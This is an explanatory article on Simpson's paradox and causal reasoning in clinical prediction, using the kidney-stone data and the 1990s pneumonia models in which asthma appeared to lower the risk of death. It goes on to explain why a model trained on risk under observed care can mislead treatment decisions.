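# Simpson's paradox in clinical data and reversed risk factors in predictive models

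## How an association can reverse when groups are pooled

Simpson's paradox occurs when an association between two variables disappears or reverses after a population is divided into groups. For example, one treatment can have a higher success rate than another among both mild and severe cases, yet a lower rate among all patients. This can happen without any miscalculation when the two treatments are given to different mixes of mild and severe cases. The paradox is named after Edward H. Simpson, a British statistician who discussed it in a short 1951 paper.

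Medical records are prone to this reversal because doctors do not assign treatments at random. They treat the patients they worry about differently, so the records mix the effects of illness with the effects of care. A predictive model trained on such records can get the direction of a risk factor wrong for its intended purpose. In the best-known case, a model of pneumonia deaths predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for patients without it.

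Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, distinguishes "Simpson's reversal", which is a matter of arithmetic, from the surprise it causes. In a Simpson's reversal, an association in pooled data has the opposite sign within every subgroup. A drug that helps the young and harms the old doesn't meet this definition, because its effect simply varies with age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) warns against confusing the two.

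### The kidney-stone data

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones in 1,052 patients. Of these, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation that removes the stone through a small incision. Treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and keyhole surgery in 289 (83%). Keyhole surgery also cost the health service about half as much, so it looked like the better choice.

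Steven Julious and Mark Mullee later took up these data as an example of Simpson's paradox. The machine-learning researcher Bottou, in *Confounding*, gives the counts by size of stone:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

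Open surgery did better on both small and large stones, but worse overall because more of its patients had large stones, which are harder to clear with either treatment. Bottou explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications unless the stones were very large. As a result, 77% of patients with large stones had open surgery, compared with 24% of those with small stones.

Each overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates to its left, and the weights are the shares of small and large stones among the patients who had that operation:

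- Open surgery: (0.931 × 0.249) + (0.730 × 0.751) = 0.78
- Keyhole surgery: (0.867 × 0.771) + (0.688 × 0.229) = 0.83

Open surgery has the higher success rate for both small and large stones. But large stones, which are harder to treat, carry three quarters of the weight in its overall rate and only one quarter in the rate for keyhole surgery. A fair comparison gives both operations the same weights. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses the shares among all 700 patients, which are 51% small stones and 49% large. With these weights, open surgery succeeds in about 83% of patients and keyhole surgery in about 78%, which reverses their order in the pooled data.

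The pooled comparison therefore depends as much on which patients doctors send for each operation as on how well the operations work. If the four success rates and the mix of keyhole patients stayed the same, raising the share of open-surgery patients with small stones from 25% to about 48% would be enough to make the pooled figures favour open surgery.

An association can reverse only if the grouping variable is related to both the treatment and the outcome. If stone size had not affected who got which operation, the two sets of weights would be equal and the association could not reverse, which is one reason researchers randomize. The two treatments' ranges of success rates must also overlap. If open surgery had done better on large stones than keyhole surgery did on small ones, no mix of patients could have hidden its advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations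 by Pavlides and Perlman in which full reversals occurred in at most about 3% of cases. That rate is a poor guide to clinical data, because the simulations drew their tables at random, whereas doctors deliberately base treatment on severity.

The example is famous because its arithmetic is clean, but these data are weak evidence about surgery. The advantage of open surgery for large stones is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, and the small-stone and pooled differences are also less than two standard errors.

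The same reversal can occur in regression models with many variables. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, reanalyses a well-known dataset on a job training programme. A regression of later earnings on participation alone gives a coefficient of −8,506 dollars, as if training lowered earnings. When Ding adds the other recorded characteristics of the participants, the coefficient becomes +1,068 (standard error 554). The sign of a coefficient can depend on which other variables are in the model, so reading it as a fact about the world requires caution.

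### What Yule and Simpson showed

The statistician George Udny Yule pointed out in 1903 that two attributes with no association within either of two groups can show one when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sleeping in one's clothes and waking up with a headache. The two are associated overall, but not among people who drank the same amount the night before.

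Simpson showed that the sensible interpretation of a table depends on what the data describe. He imagined 52 patients, among whom half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered, so the treatment looked useless. Among men, however, 61% of the treated recovered against 57% of the untreated, and among women 44% against 40%. Simpson thought the separate figures for men and women were clearly the ones to believe. He then gave a second example, about a pack of playing cards, in which the pooled table gave the sensible answer. Pearl remarks that Simpson's observation about interpretation went largely unnoticed for thirty years, until Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 that the same data can call for the pooled table in one setting and the split table in another.

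### One table, two answers

A small table of Pearl's makes the point concrete. Eighty patients fall into two groups, and half of the eighty take a drug:

| Recovered | Group 1 | Group 2 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| No drug | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Suppose first that group 1 is the men and group 2 the women. Men recover more often than women, with or without the drug, and are also more likely to take it. The drug lowers the recovery rate by ten points in each sex, and it looks better in the pooled data only because most of those who took it were men. Half of the eighty patients are men and half are women, and weighting the sexes equally gives a recovery rate of 40% with the drug and 50% without, so nobody should take it.

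Suppose the numbers stay the same, but group 1 is now the patients whose blood pressure was normal some weeks after treatment began, and group 2 is those whose pressure was still high. Suppose also that a coin toss decided who got the drug. Thirty of the 40 treated patients ended up with normal pressure, against 10 of the 40 untreated. The drug moves patients into the healthier group. The pooled figures, 50% against 40%, give its effect correctly, while a comparison within each group would omit the benefit that comes through blood pressure. In this case, patients should take the drug.

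The two stories differ in the direction of causation, which a causal diagram shows with arrows. In the first story, sex is a confounder, a common cause of the factor under study and the outcome that distorts the association between them. The diagram is drug ← sex → recovery, plus an arrow from drug to recovery. Stone size is also a confounder in the kidney data. In the second story, blood pressure is a mediator, a variable on the causal path from the factor to the outcome. The diagram is drug → blood pressure → recovery, plus a direct arrow from drug to recovery.

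No amount of data on these three variables is enough to distinguish the two diagrams, because each can generate any set of figures that the other can. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, therefore warns epidemiologists that whether to adjust for a variable is a causal question, and that it is dangerous to rely on statistical criteria to answer it. In a letter, *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, Charig (1995) quotes Julious and Mullee's description of confounding as what happens when exposure and outcome are both "strongly associated with a third variable". Blood pressure in the second story fits that description, but adjusting for it would be a mistake.

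Even when the causal diagram is settled, whether to use pooled or age-specific figures depends on the question. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a larger share of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) treats age as a mediator, since the country affects how old the confirmed cases are. The pooled figures then describe the total effect of country on fatality, including the part that comes from having older patients. Comparing how a 60-year-old would have fared in each country requires a direct effect, with age held fixed.

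### Colliders and the rule for adjusting

The third kind of variable is the collider, which two others cause. Selecting patients on a collider creates an association between its causes. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) give the classic medical case, Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated diseases can become negatively correlated among hospital patients. Imagine that each disease independently affects a tenth of the population and that a hospital admits exactly the people who have at least one of them. Among admitted patients, a tenth of those with the first disease have the second, but all of those without the first have the second, since otherwise they would not have been admitted. The first disease therefore seems to protect against the second, but only because of the admission rule. Real hospitals are less strict, but every hospital dataset is limited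 to patients selected in some similar way.

Miguel Hernán, David Clayton and Niels Keiding pointed out in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (2011) that Simpson's card example also involved a collider. That is why the combined table was the sensible one in that example.

Pearl offers a rule that covers all these cases, the back-door criterion. To estimate the total effect of X on Y by adjusting for a variable Z, two things should hold. Z must not be a consequence of X. And Z must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, since such paths carry association that X did not cause. Adjusting for a confounder blocks a path of this kind, whereas adjusting for a collider opens one that was closed. Where the rule holds, the effect follows from a formula:

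P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z

Here "do(X)" means that somebody sets X, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. The formula is the calculation with equal weights from the kidney data. It averages the success rates for each stone size according to how common that size is among all patients.

The same framework explains why the reversal seems paradoxical. Pearl proves that an action which raises the chance of an outcome in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, provided the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. A drug does not change anyone's sex, so we are right to think that a drug that really harmed both men and women could not help people in general. Pearl's condition fails when the subgroups are defined by blood pressure, because a drug can change a patient's blood pressure.

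Dong, Cai and Zhao, however, argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that some reversals have nothing to do with confounding, and that chance patterns in small samples are one source of them. This is a practical concern for anyone splitting hospital data into ever finer groups. A deeper limitation is that Pearl's rule still requires somebody to supply the causal diagram. Bottou asks what would happen to the kidney data if the availability of an experienced surgeon had influenced both the choice of operation and its success. The conclusion might reverse again, and nobody can tell from the recorded variables.

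### Where the asthma case differs

Stone size precedes the choice of operation and influences it. In the asthma case, the third variable is treatment, which follows from the risk factor. Asthma leads to intensive care, which affects the risk of death, and asthma also affects that risk directly. Intensive care is therefore a mediator. The name "confounding by treatment", which people sometimes use for this problem, is imprecise because intensive care does not cause asthma.

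Calling the asthma case Simpson's paradox matters mainly because the name suggests the wrong remedy. Adjusting for stone size corrects the comparison of two kidney stone operations. In the asthma case, the pooled figures may already be a fair account of how asthmatic patients fared under the care they received, but they don't show how dangerous pneumonia would be for the same patients without that care.

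Splitting the patients by treatment does not straightforwardly show how asthma affects the risk of death. Doctors send patients to intensive care because they have asthma or because their pneumonia is severe, which makes intensive care a collider (asthma → intensive care ← severity → death). Some patients with asthma are there largely because of the asthma, while those without it had to be very ill to be admitted. Asthma could then look protective even among intensive-care patients, for a reason unrelated to how well the care worked.

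Confounding by indication is a different problem that often occurs in the same data. It arises when patients receive a treatment for reasons that also predict their outcome, which biases estimates of the treatment's effect. The kidney stone data are an example. So is the high death rate in most intensive care units, which is not evidence that intensive care kills patients. In the asthma case, confounding by indication becomes a problem when someone tries to estimate how many deaths intensive care prevented.

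### Why good predictions do not settle it

Model builders usually judge a predictive model by its AUC and its calibration. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives a large group of patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them die.

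AUC and calibration both compare predictions with outcomes under the treatments patients actually received. For example, a model that predicts success for the 700 kidney stone patients from the type of operation alone would give 78% for open surgery and 83% for keyhole surgery. Its AUC on those patients is only 0.54, but its calibration is perfect. Adding stone size to the model raises the AUC to 0.64 and keeps the calibration perfect. A doctor who chose operations by the first model would send every patient for keyhole surgery, which is less successful in the table for both small and large stones, and a calibration check on the same 700 patients would not reveal the problem.

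## The asthma finding in the pneumonia data

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University looked for a way to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, which cost over $3 billion. Treating patients at home is cheaper, and those with mild cases are usually more comfortable there. As part of the Cost-Effective Health Care project, the researchers trained models to predict which patients would die. Doctors could then consult the models when they were unsure whether to admit someone.

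The project's doctors wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled low-risk, according to Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that goal, because about nine in ten patients survived and a model could reach that accuracy by labelling everyone low-risk. Ambrosino and colleagues used a program that learns if-then rules, and they set how heavily it penalized a low-risk label for a patient who died, relative to a high-risk label for a survivor. When the two errors were penalized equally, the rules labelled 99% of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 422 of those patients died. When the first error was penalized 30 times as heavily, the rules labelled 1,521 patients (35%) low-risk, of whom 15 died, which meets the target.

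### The hospital records

The records came from the MedisGroups Comparative Hospital Database, which the company MediQual compiled mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the data in detail. The database covers patients discharged from 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. The researchers selected 14,199 adults who had come from home or a nursing home with pneumonia as their main diagnosis, excluding people with HIV and anyone hospitalized in the previous week. Clinical experts then chose 46 of more than 250 findings, including age, a history of asthma, blood tests and chest X-rays.

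Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (about 11%) died in hospital. Patients discharged alive counted as survivors, even if they died later. All the patients were inpatients, so the data don't show how similar people fared at home.

The database codes both normal and missing values as zero. For example, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, and nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute, the range that includes nearly all healthy people. A zero for asthma can also mean either that the patient did not have it or that it is missing from the medical notes, so the comparison group probably includes some people with asthma.

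The timing of the findings is also a problem. Cooper and colleagues describe them as findings at "initial presentation", but MediQual's staff recorded the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, by which time treatment had begun. Patients under close observation also have more measurements taken, and so more chances to produce an extreme one. Ambrosino and colleagues note that an emergency doctor would typically have all of these findings when deciding whether to admit someone. That is reasonable for the kinds of test involved, but the doctor would have the first values, not the worst from the next two days.

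### The rule and the decision against neural nets

The asthma story comes mainly from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), a paper published two decades later by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Rich Caruana, the first author, had worked on the Pittsburgh project. According to the paper, the rule-learning program learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the rule looked wrong.

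Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The rule therefore described the records correctly. But the project's goal was to decide who needed a hospital bed, and the rule would have counted asthma as a reason not to admit a patient.

When rules conflicted, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and followed the larger total, so the asthma rule alone would not have sent every patient with asthma home. A patient with asthma and dangerously low blood pressure would probably still have counted as high-risk. The rule was most dangerous for patients with asthma whose pneumonia otherwise looked mild.

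The project's most accurate models were neural nets, and the team assumed that they had learned the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues say this error was fixable, for instance by retraining the nets without the asthma patients or the asthma variable. The team worried more about similar errors that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a neural net might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

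The team therefore kept only models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but people could see the negative weight and change it.

This choice reduced accuracy only slightly. On these data, Caruana and colleagues put the neural nets' AUC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression. In their 1997 comparison of eight models, Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the project's purpose, the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive. They set each model to select between 10% and 60% of patients as survivors, and at every setting the death rates were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that showing a real difference between logistic regression and any of the other models would take at least 27,000 test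 patients, and in some cases more than two million.

No doctor used the neural net on patients, so the asthma pattern harmed nobody. People noticed the hazard before deployment partly by luck, because someone had also trained a readable model on the same data.

The written record from the 1990s supports only part of this account. The 1995 and 1997 papers both list asthma among their variables, but neither prints a rule about it. Their sample rules concern age, blood oxygen and blood pressure. The 1997 paper does raise the worry about unreadable models. It calls the "black-box nature" of neural nets a weakness because it is hard to see what a net has learned or to correct it with medical knowledge.

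There is less evidence for the intensive-care explanation. The 2015 paper doesn't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how many of them died. A later account by Caruana, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), is more tentative. It attributes the explanation to doctors at a project meeting, who said that most patients with asthma were "probably" admitted immediately, "or possibly even" admitted to intensive care. Caruana adds that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

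Everyone in the database was admitted to hospital, so admission alone cannot fully explain the asthma finding. The patients with asthma must have differed in some other way, such as getting more intensive care, getting care earlier or arriving with milder pneumonia. It is medically plausible that they would have had a much higher risk without hospital care, but this is a clinical judgement, since the database has no untreated patients to compare them with.

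### How a GA2M is built

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a model that they hoped would be as accurate as a neural net and as readable as logistic regression. A GA2M is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. Its prediction is a sum of one-feature and two-feature curves that a person can inspect and edit. For the risk of death, it has the form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

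The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which can be drawn as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pair terms. Unlike a straight line, a curve can represent a feature such as body temperature, where both very low and very high values are dangerous.

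The program builds the model in stages:

1. It learns the one-feature curves. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the usual method. The program fits a shallow decision tree using only the first feature, then another using only the second, and so on through all the features, and it repeats this cycle many times. Each tree corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left. Because no tree uses more than one feature, the trees for age add up to a single curve for age.
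2. It looks for interactions. With the one-feature curves in place, the program examines the remaining errors and ranks every pair of features by how much the pair would help to explain them. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), introduced this step. The 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs.
3. It adds the best pairs. The number comes from cross-validation, which means testing each candidate model on parts of the training data held back for the purpose. The pneumonia model kept ten pairs, giving it 56 terms in all.
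4. It adjusts each term to average zero over the training patients, and sets β₀ so that the average predicted risk equals the observed death rate.

Caruana and colleagues also trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, a technique called bagging. The spread among the 100 versions gives a rough error bar for each part of a curve.

To make a prediction, the model looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the scores. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If the baseline risk is 10% (a log-odds of −2.20) and a patient's other scores add up to zero, the predicted risk is about 8% at age 40 and 14% at age 86. The last step in the list makes the curves easy to read, since a score above zero always means a higher risk than the baseline.

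Software for GA2Ms is now widely available. *InterpretML* (2019) presents a library that includes a version called the explainable boosting machine. An engineering paper, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), uses the same kind of model and cautions that its explanations may not make sense to an expert in the field, even though the model is accurate and transparent. The asthma curve has this problem. A GA2M makes strange patterns visible, but its training does not prevent it from learning them.

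### What the GA2M found

Caruana and colleagues split the 14,199 patients as the 1997 study had, with 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. They trained a GA2M and compared it with four other methods. Two of these, random forests and LogitBoost, combine many small models and are hard to interpret.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
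| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| GAM (one-feature curves only) | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.857 |

Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are small. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from how it handles continuous measurements. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors had defined, such as ages 69 to 72. The GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same ranges. The ten pairs added only 0.003 to its AUC.

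The GA2M, the model that ranked patients best, had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This was the same association that had alarmed the project's doctors twenty years earlier. Caruana and colleagues could see the problem in the graph for asthma and fix it by removing the asthma term or redrawing its graph.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) found the pattern again in a generalized additive model trained on the same 14,199 patients. These repeated findings are good evidence that the pattern is in this database and doesn't depend on one learning method. But they all come from the same patients, treated in the late 1980s, so they provide little evidence about whether asthma would look protective in another hospital's records.

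Even in a readable model, the asthma graph shows only part of asthma's effect. The 46 features also include the number of diseases a patient has, which counts asthma. A patient with asthma therefore gets the asthma score plus whatever the extra disease adds on the curve for number of diseases. That curve rises slowly between one and three diseases, which would offset part of asthma's apparent benefit. Measuring how much the model's prediction changes with asthma requires changing both features together.

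The GA2M also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained both, as with asthma, and said they would edit or remove the two terms if further investigation confirmed it. Without that confirmation, the explanation is a guess based on the similarity to the asthma pattern. In 2017, Caruana named heart disease and chest pain as the additional examples and did not mention chronic lung disease.

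The chest-pain variable shows why checking a feature's original definition is worthwhile. Caruana and colleagues call it a history of chest pain, and Caruana later suggested that such patients are already in regular contact with doctors. In the 1997 paper, however, the variable is *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing caused by inflammation around the lungs. Pneumonia itself can cause it. The pain might well bring someone to hospital early, but that person may not already have been under medical care.

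The 2015 paper also describes a much larger case, a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. It used 3,956 features and was trained on data from 195,901 patients. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and receive regular care as outpatients. As with asthma, a sign of serious illness lowered the predicted risk, apparently because of the care these patients receive.

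Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of these curves as causal, because adding or removing other features can change a curve, just as it can change the coefficient in the job-training example. A negative asthma score means that patients with asthma died less often, given the other features in the model.

### The assumption about home treatment

Using a model trained only on inpatients to guide decisions about home treatment requires an extra assumption. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had made the same point in 1995. They renamed the model's two outputs from "outpatient therapy" and "admit" to "low risk" and "high risk" because the data could support only the second pair of labels.

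The assumption is reasonable for many patients. A healthy 25-year-old with mild pneumonia is unlikely to die in hospital or at home, because the illness is not very dangerous. But a death rate can also be low because hospital treatment is working. The records alone do not show which explanation is correct, and the asthma rule appears to reflect the effect of treatment.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients whose pneumonia looks equally mild:

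| | Deaths if treated in hospital | Deaths if treated at home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5 | 50 |
| Patients without asthma | 10 | 12 |

The database contains only the first column of numbers. A model that learned that column perfectly would assign a risk of 0.5% to the patients with asthma and 1% to the others. Both groups meet the project's 1% target, so the model would recommend home treatment for everyone. Sending everyone home would cause two extra deaths among the patients without asthma and 45 among those with it.

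A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. If the doctors lowered it from 1% to 0.5% and followed the model, they would keep the patients without asthma in hospital and send home only those with asthma. More data of the same kind would not help either, since it would only make the figures in the hospital column more precise.

Cooper and colleagues understood that their data were not ideal. They wrote that the best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill people would be kept at home. They suggested randomizing the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model, and comparing their patients' outcomes. They also planned to use a newer dataset that included outpatients, and to build models that predicted outcomes separately for home and hospital treatment.

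### The 2005 neural net

Many of the same researchers, including Caruana, recommended a neural net in a paper based on the newer dataset, a recommendation that seldom fits easily into retellings of the asthma story. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used records of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax in Canada, some treated in hospital and some at home. They predicted "dire outcomes", which included death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

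Of the 11 models in the 2005 paper, a neural net had the highest AUC, 0.863, and logistic regression had the lowest, 0.774. Caruana and colleagues appear to mean this comparison when they write in 2015 that neural nets beat logistic regression by a wide margin on one dataset. The margin is wide partly because that logistic regression did poorly. With 1,200 training patients instead of 1,601, the neural net scored 0.866 and logistic regression 0.828. The 2005 paper suggests that the way the logistic regression selected its variables may have caused its lower score with 1,601 patients. A rule-based model scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the neural net.

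Asthma was among the 196 variables available to the models, but the final rules and the final logistic regression both left it out. This is weak evidence about asthma, because the dataset was much smaller and the outcome was different. For example, an asthma patient who entered intensive care with respiratory failure counted here as having a dire outcome even if the treatment succeeded. The neural net used all 196 variables, but the paper does not report how asthma affected its predictions.

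The researchers then estimated what would happen if doctors followed the neural net's advice. It recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually treated 280 patients at home, of whom five (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that the reduction in admissions would have saved 1.479 billion dollars a year if applied to all pneumonia patients in US emergency departments. They called this analysis preliminary and said that the benefits would need experimental study.

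The estimate still depends on the assumption that the patients the neural net would send home would have had the same outcomes there as they had in hospital. Although the data now included outpatients, the net gave each patient a single risk rather than separate risks for home and hospital. The researchers argued that the assumption was more plausible because the model sent home only patients at very low risk, but this argument fails for the patients with asthma in the invented example. They also cited a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality prediction reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. The trial supports the general approach, but an average result across all patients could hide harm to a small group such as those with asthma.

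The assumption matters most for the 132 patients whom doctors admitted but the neural net would have sent home. The paper's counts imply that three of them (2.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with two (0.8%) of the 262 patients whom doctors treated at home, as the neural net would have. These numbers are too small to show a real difference. But the 1.3% figure combines both groups, and most of those patients were treated at home anyway. The outcomes recorded for the 132 followed hospital treatment, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened at home.

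## Choosing which risk the model should predict

The pneumonia researchers wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely send home, but their models predicted deaths under whatever care patients had received. To avoid this mismatch, model builders should first write down the decision the model will inform, including who the patients are, what the doctor is choosing between and when the doctor must choose. For pneumonia, the decision is whether to admit an adult who has just arrived at an emergency department. The doctor needs two predictions for each patient, the risk of dying within, say, 30 days if sent home and the same risk if admitted.

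Many researchers build a model without first choosing which risk it should predict. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Eleven of the studies aimed primarily to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO. Yet all 58 used data only from patients who had received it, so their models could not show how patients would fare without it. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues more broadly that clinical researchers usually treat prediction as a goal in itself, when its purpose should be to inform the choice of treatment.

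### How intensive care can reverse a risk

Suppose that a share p of pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care. Their overall death rate is a weighted average:

P(death | asthma) = p × (risk with intensive care) + (1 − p) × (risk without intensive care)

The same formula holds for patients without asthma, with their own share and two risks. The share p is the hospital's treatment policy for patients with asthma. In general, a treatment policy is the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a treatment at a given hospital and time. A model trained without treatment data learns only the total on the left side of the formula.

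An invented hospital shows how the sign can reverse. It treats 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 500 have asthma:

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 9,500 |
| Share who get intensive care | 90% | 15% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 6% | 4% |
| Risk of death without intensive care | 20% | 12% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 27 of 450 | 57 of 1,425 |
| Deaths elsewhere in the hospital | 10 of 50 | 969 of 8,075 |
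| All deaths | 37 (7.4%) | 1,026 (10.8%) |

Patients with asthma die more often than patients without it both in intensive care and outside it, but less often overall. This is a Simpson's reversal, with intensive care as the mediator. To keep the example simple, we assume that chance alone decides which patients within each group get intensive care. The table then shows the risks each whole group would face with or without intensive care. Real doctors also consider severity, so real death rates split by treatment can't be interpreted this way.

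Without intensive care, asthma adds 8 percentage points to the risk of death. But intensive care lowers the average risk by 12.6 points (90% of 14) for patients with asthma and by only 1.2 points (15% of 8) for other patients. This difference of 11.4 points is larger than the 8 points that asthma adds, so asthma appears to lower the risk of death by 3.4 points.

How large must p be for this to happen? Call the risks for patients with asthma r₁ with intensive care and r₀ without it, and call the overall death rate of the other patients m. Asthma looks protective when p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀ is less than m. If intensive care lowers the risk, this rearranges to:

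p > (r₀ − m) / (r₀ − r₁)

In the invented hospital, the right-hand side is (20 − 10.8) / (20 − 6), or about 0.66. Asthma therefore looks protective if more than about 66% of patients with asthma get intensive care. The treatment must also lower their risk below the other patients' 10.8%. If it lowered their risk only to 11%, they would die more often than the other patients even if all of them received it.

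The threshold also depends on how the hospital treats patients without asthma. If none of them went to intensive care, 12% would die and the threshold would fall to 57%. If three quarters of them went, only 6% would die, and asthma could not look protective at any value of p. Two hospitals with identical patients and equally good intensive care could therefore produce models with opposite signs for asthma because they allocate beds differently.

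Suppose doctors see the 7.4% and send all 500 patients with asthma home. If the risk at home is the same 20% as in hospital without intensive care, 100 of them will die instead of 37. The number would probably be higher, since patients on an ordinary ward still have nurses and oxygen.

### Observed care or a stated treatment

All three figures are correct, but they measure different risks. The 7.4% is a risk under observed care, meaning the probability of the outcome for patients with these features under whatever treatment they received in the data. The 20% and the 6% are risks under a stated treatment, meaning the probability of the outcome if every patient with these features received one specified treatment, or none.

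In the slides for his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the original pneumonia model as "correct for actuarial use". It would suit a health insurer, but it would need repair before doctors used it to choose treatments. If the invented hospital goes on treating patients as before, an insurer should expect 37 deaths among the 500 patients with asthma. Repairing the model by raising their predicted risk to 20% would make that forecast 63 deaths too high. A planner estimating next year's deaths also needs the risk under observed care, and so does a patient who wants to know what usually happens to people in the same position. Van Geloven and colleagues likewise see care planning and psychological support as suitable uses for ordinary prediction models.

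The same insurer would need a different figure to decide whether to stop paying for intensive care for patients with asthma, because the 7.4% depends on that care.

Doctors often use risk models to decide who should start a treatment. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that this assumes the model predicts the risk without the treatment. British doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years, so it does not quite predict untreated risk. Some people may look low-risk partly because others like them later took statins. The mismatch is still common. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, reports that most available models in that field estimate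 prognosis under the care patients actually received.

A low risk under observed care is more dangerous to act on than a high one, because it can lead doctors to reduce treatment that may be keeping the risk low. A high risk is also hard to interpret. Van Geloven and colleagues note that it may suggest more aggressive treatment, but it doesn't show how much that treatment would help. "Current care" is often so poorly defined that it is unclear what more aggressive treatment would be.

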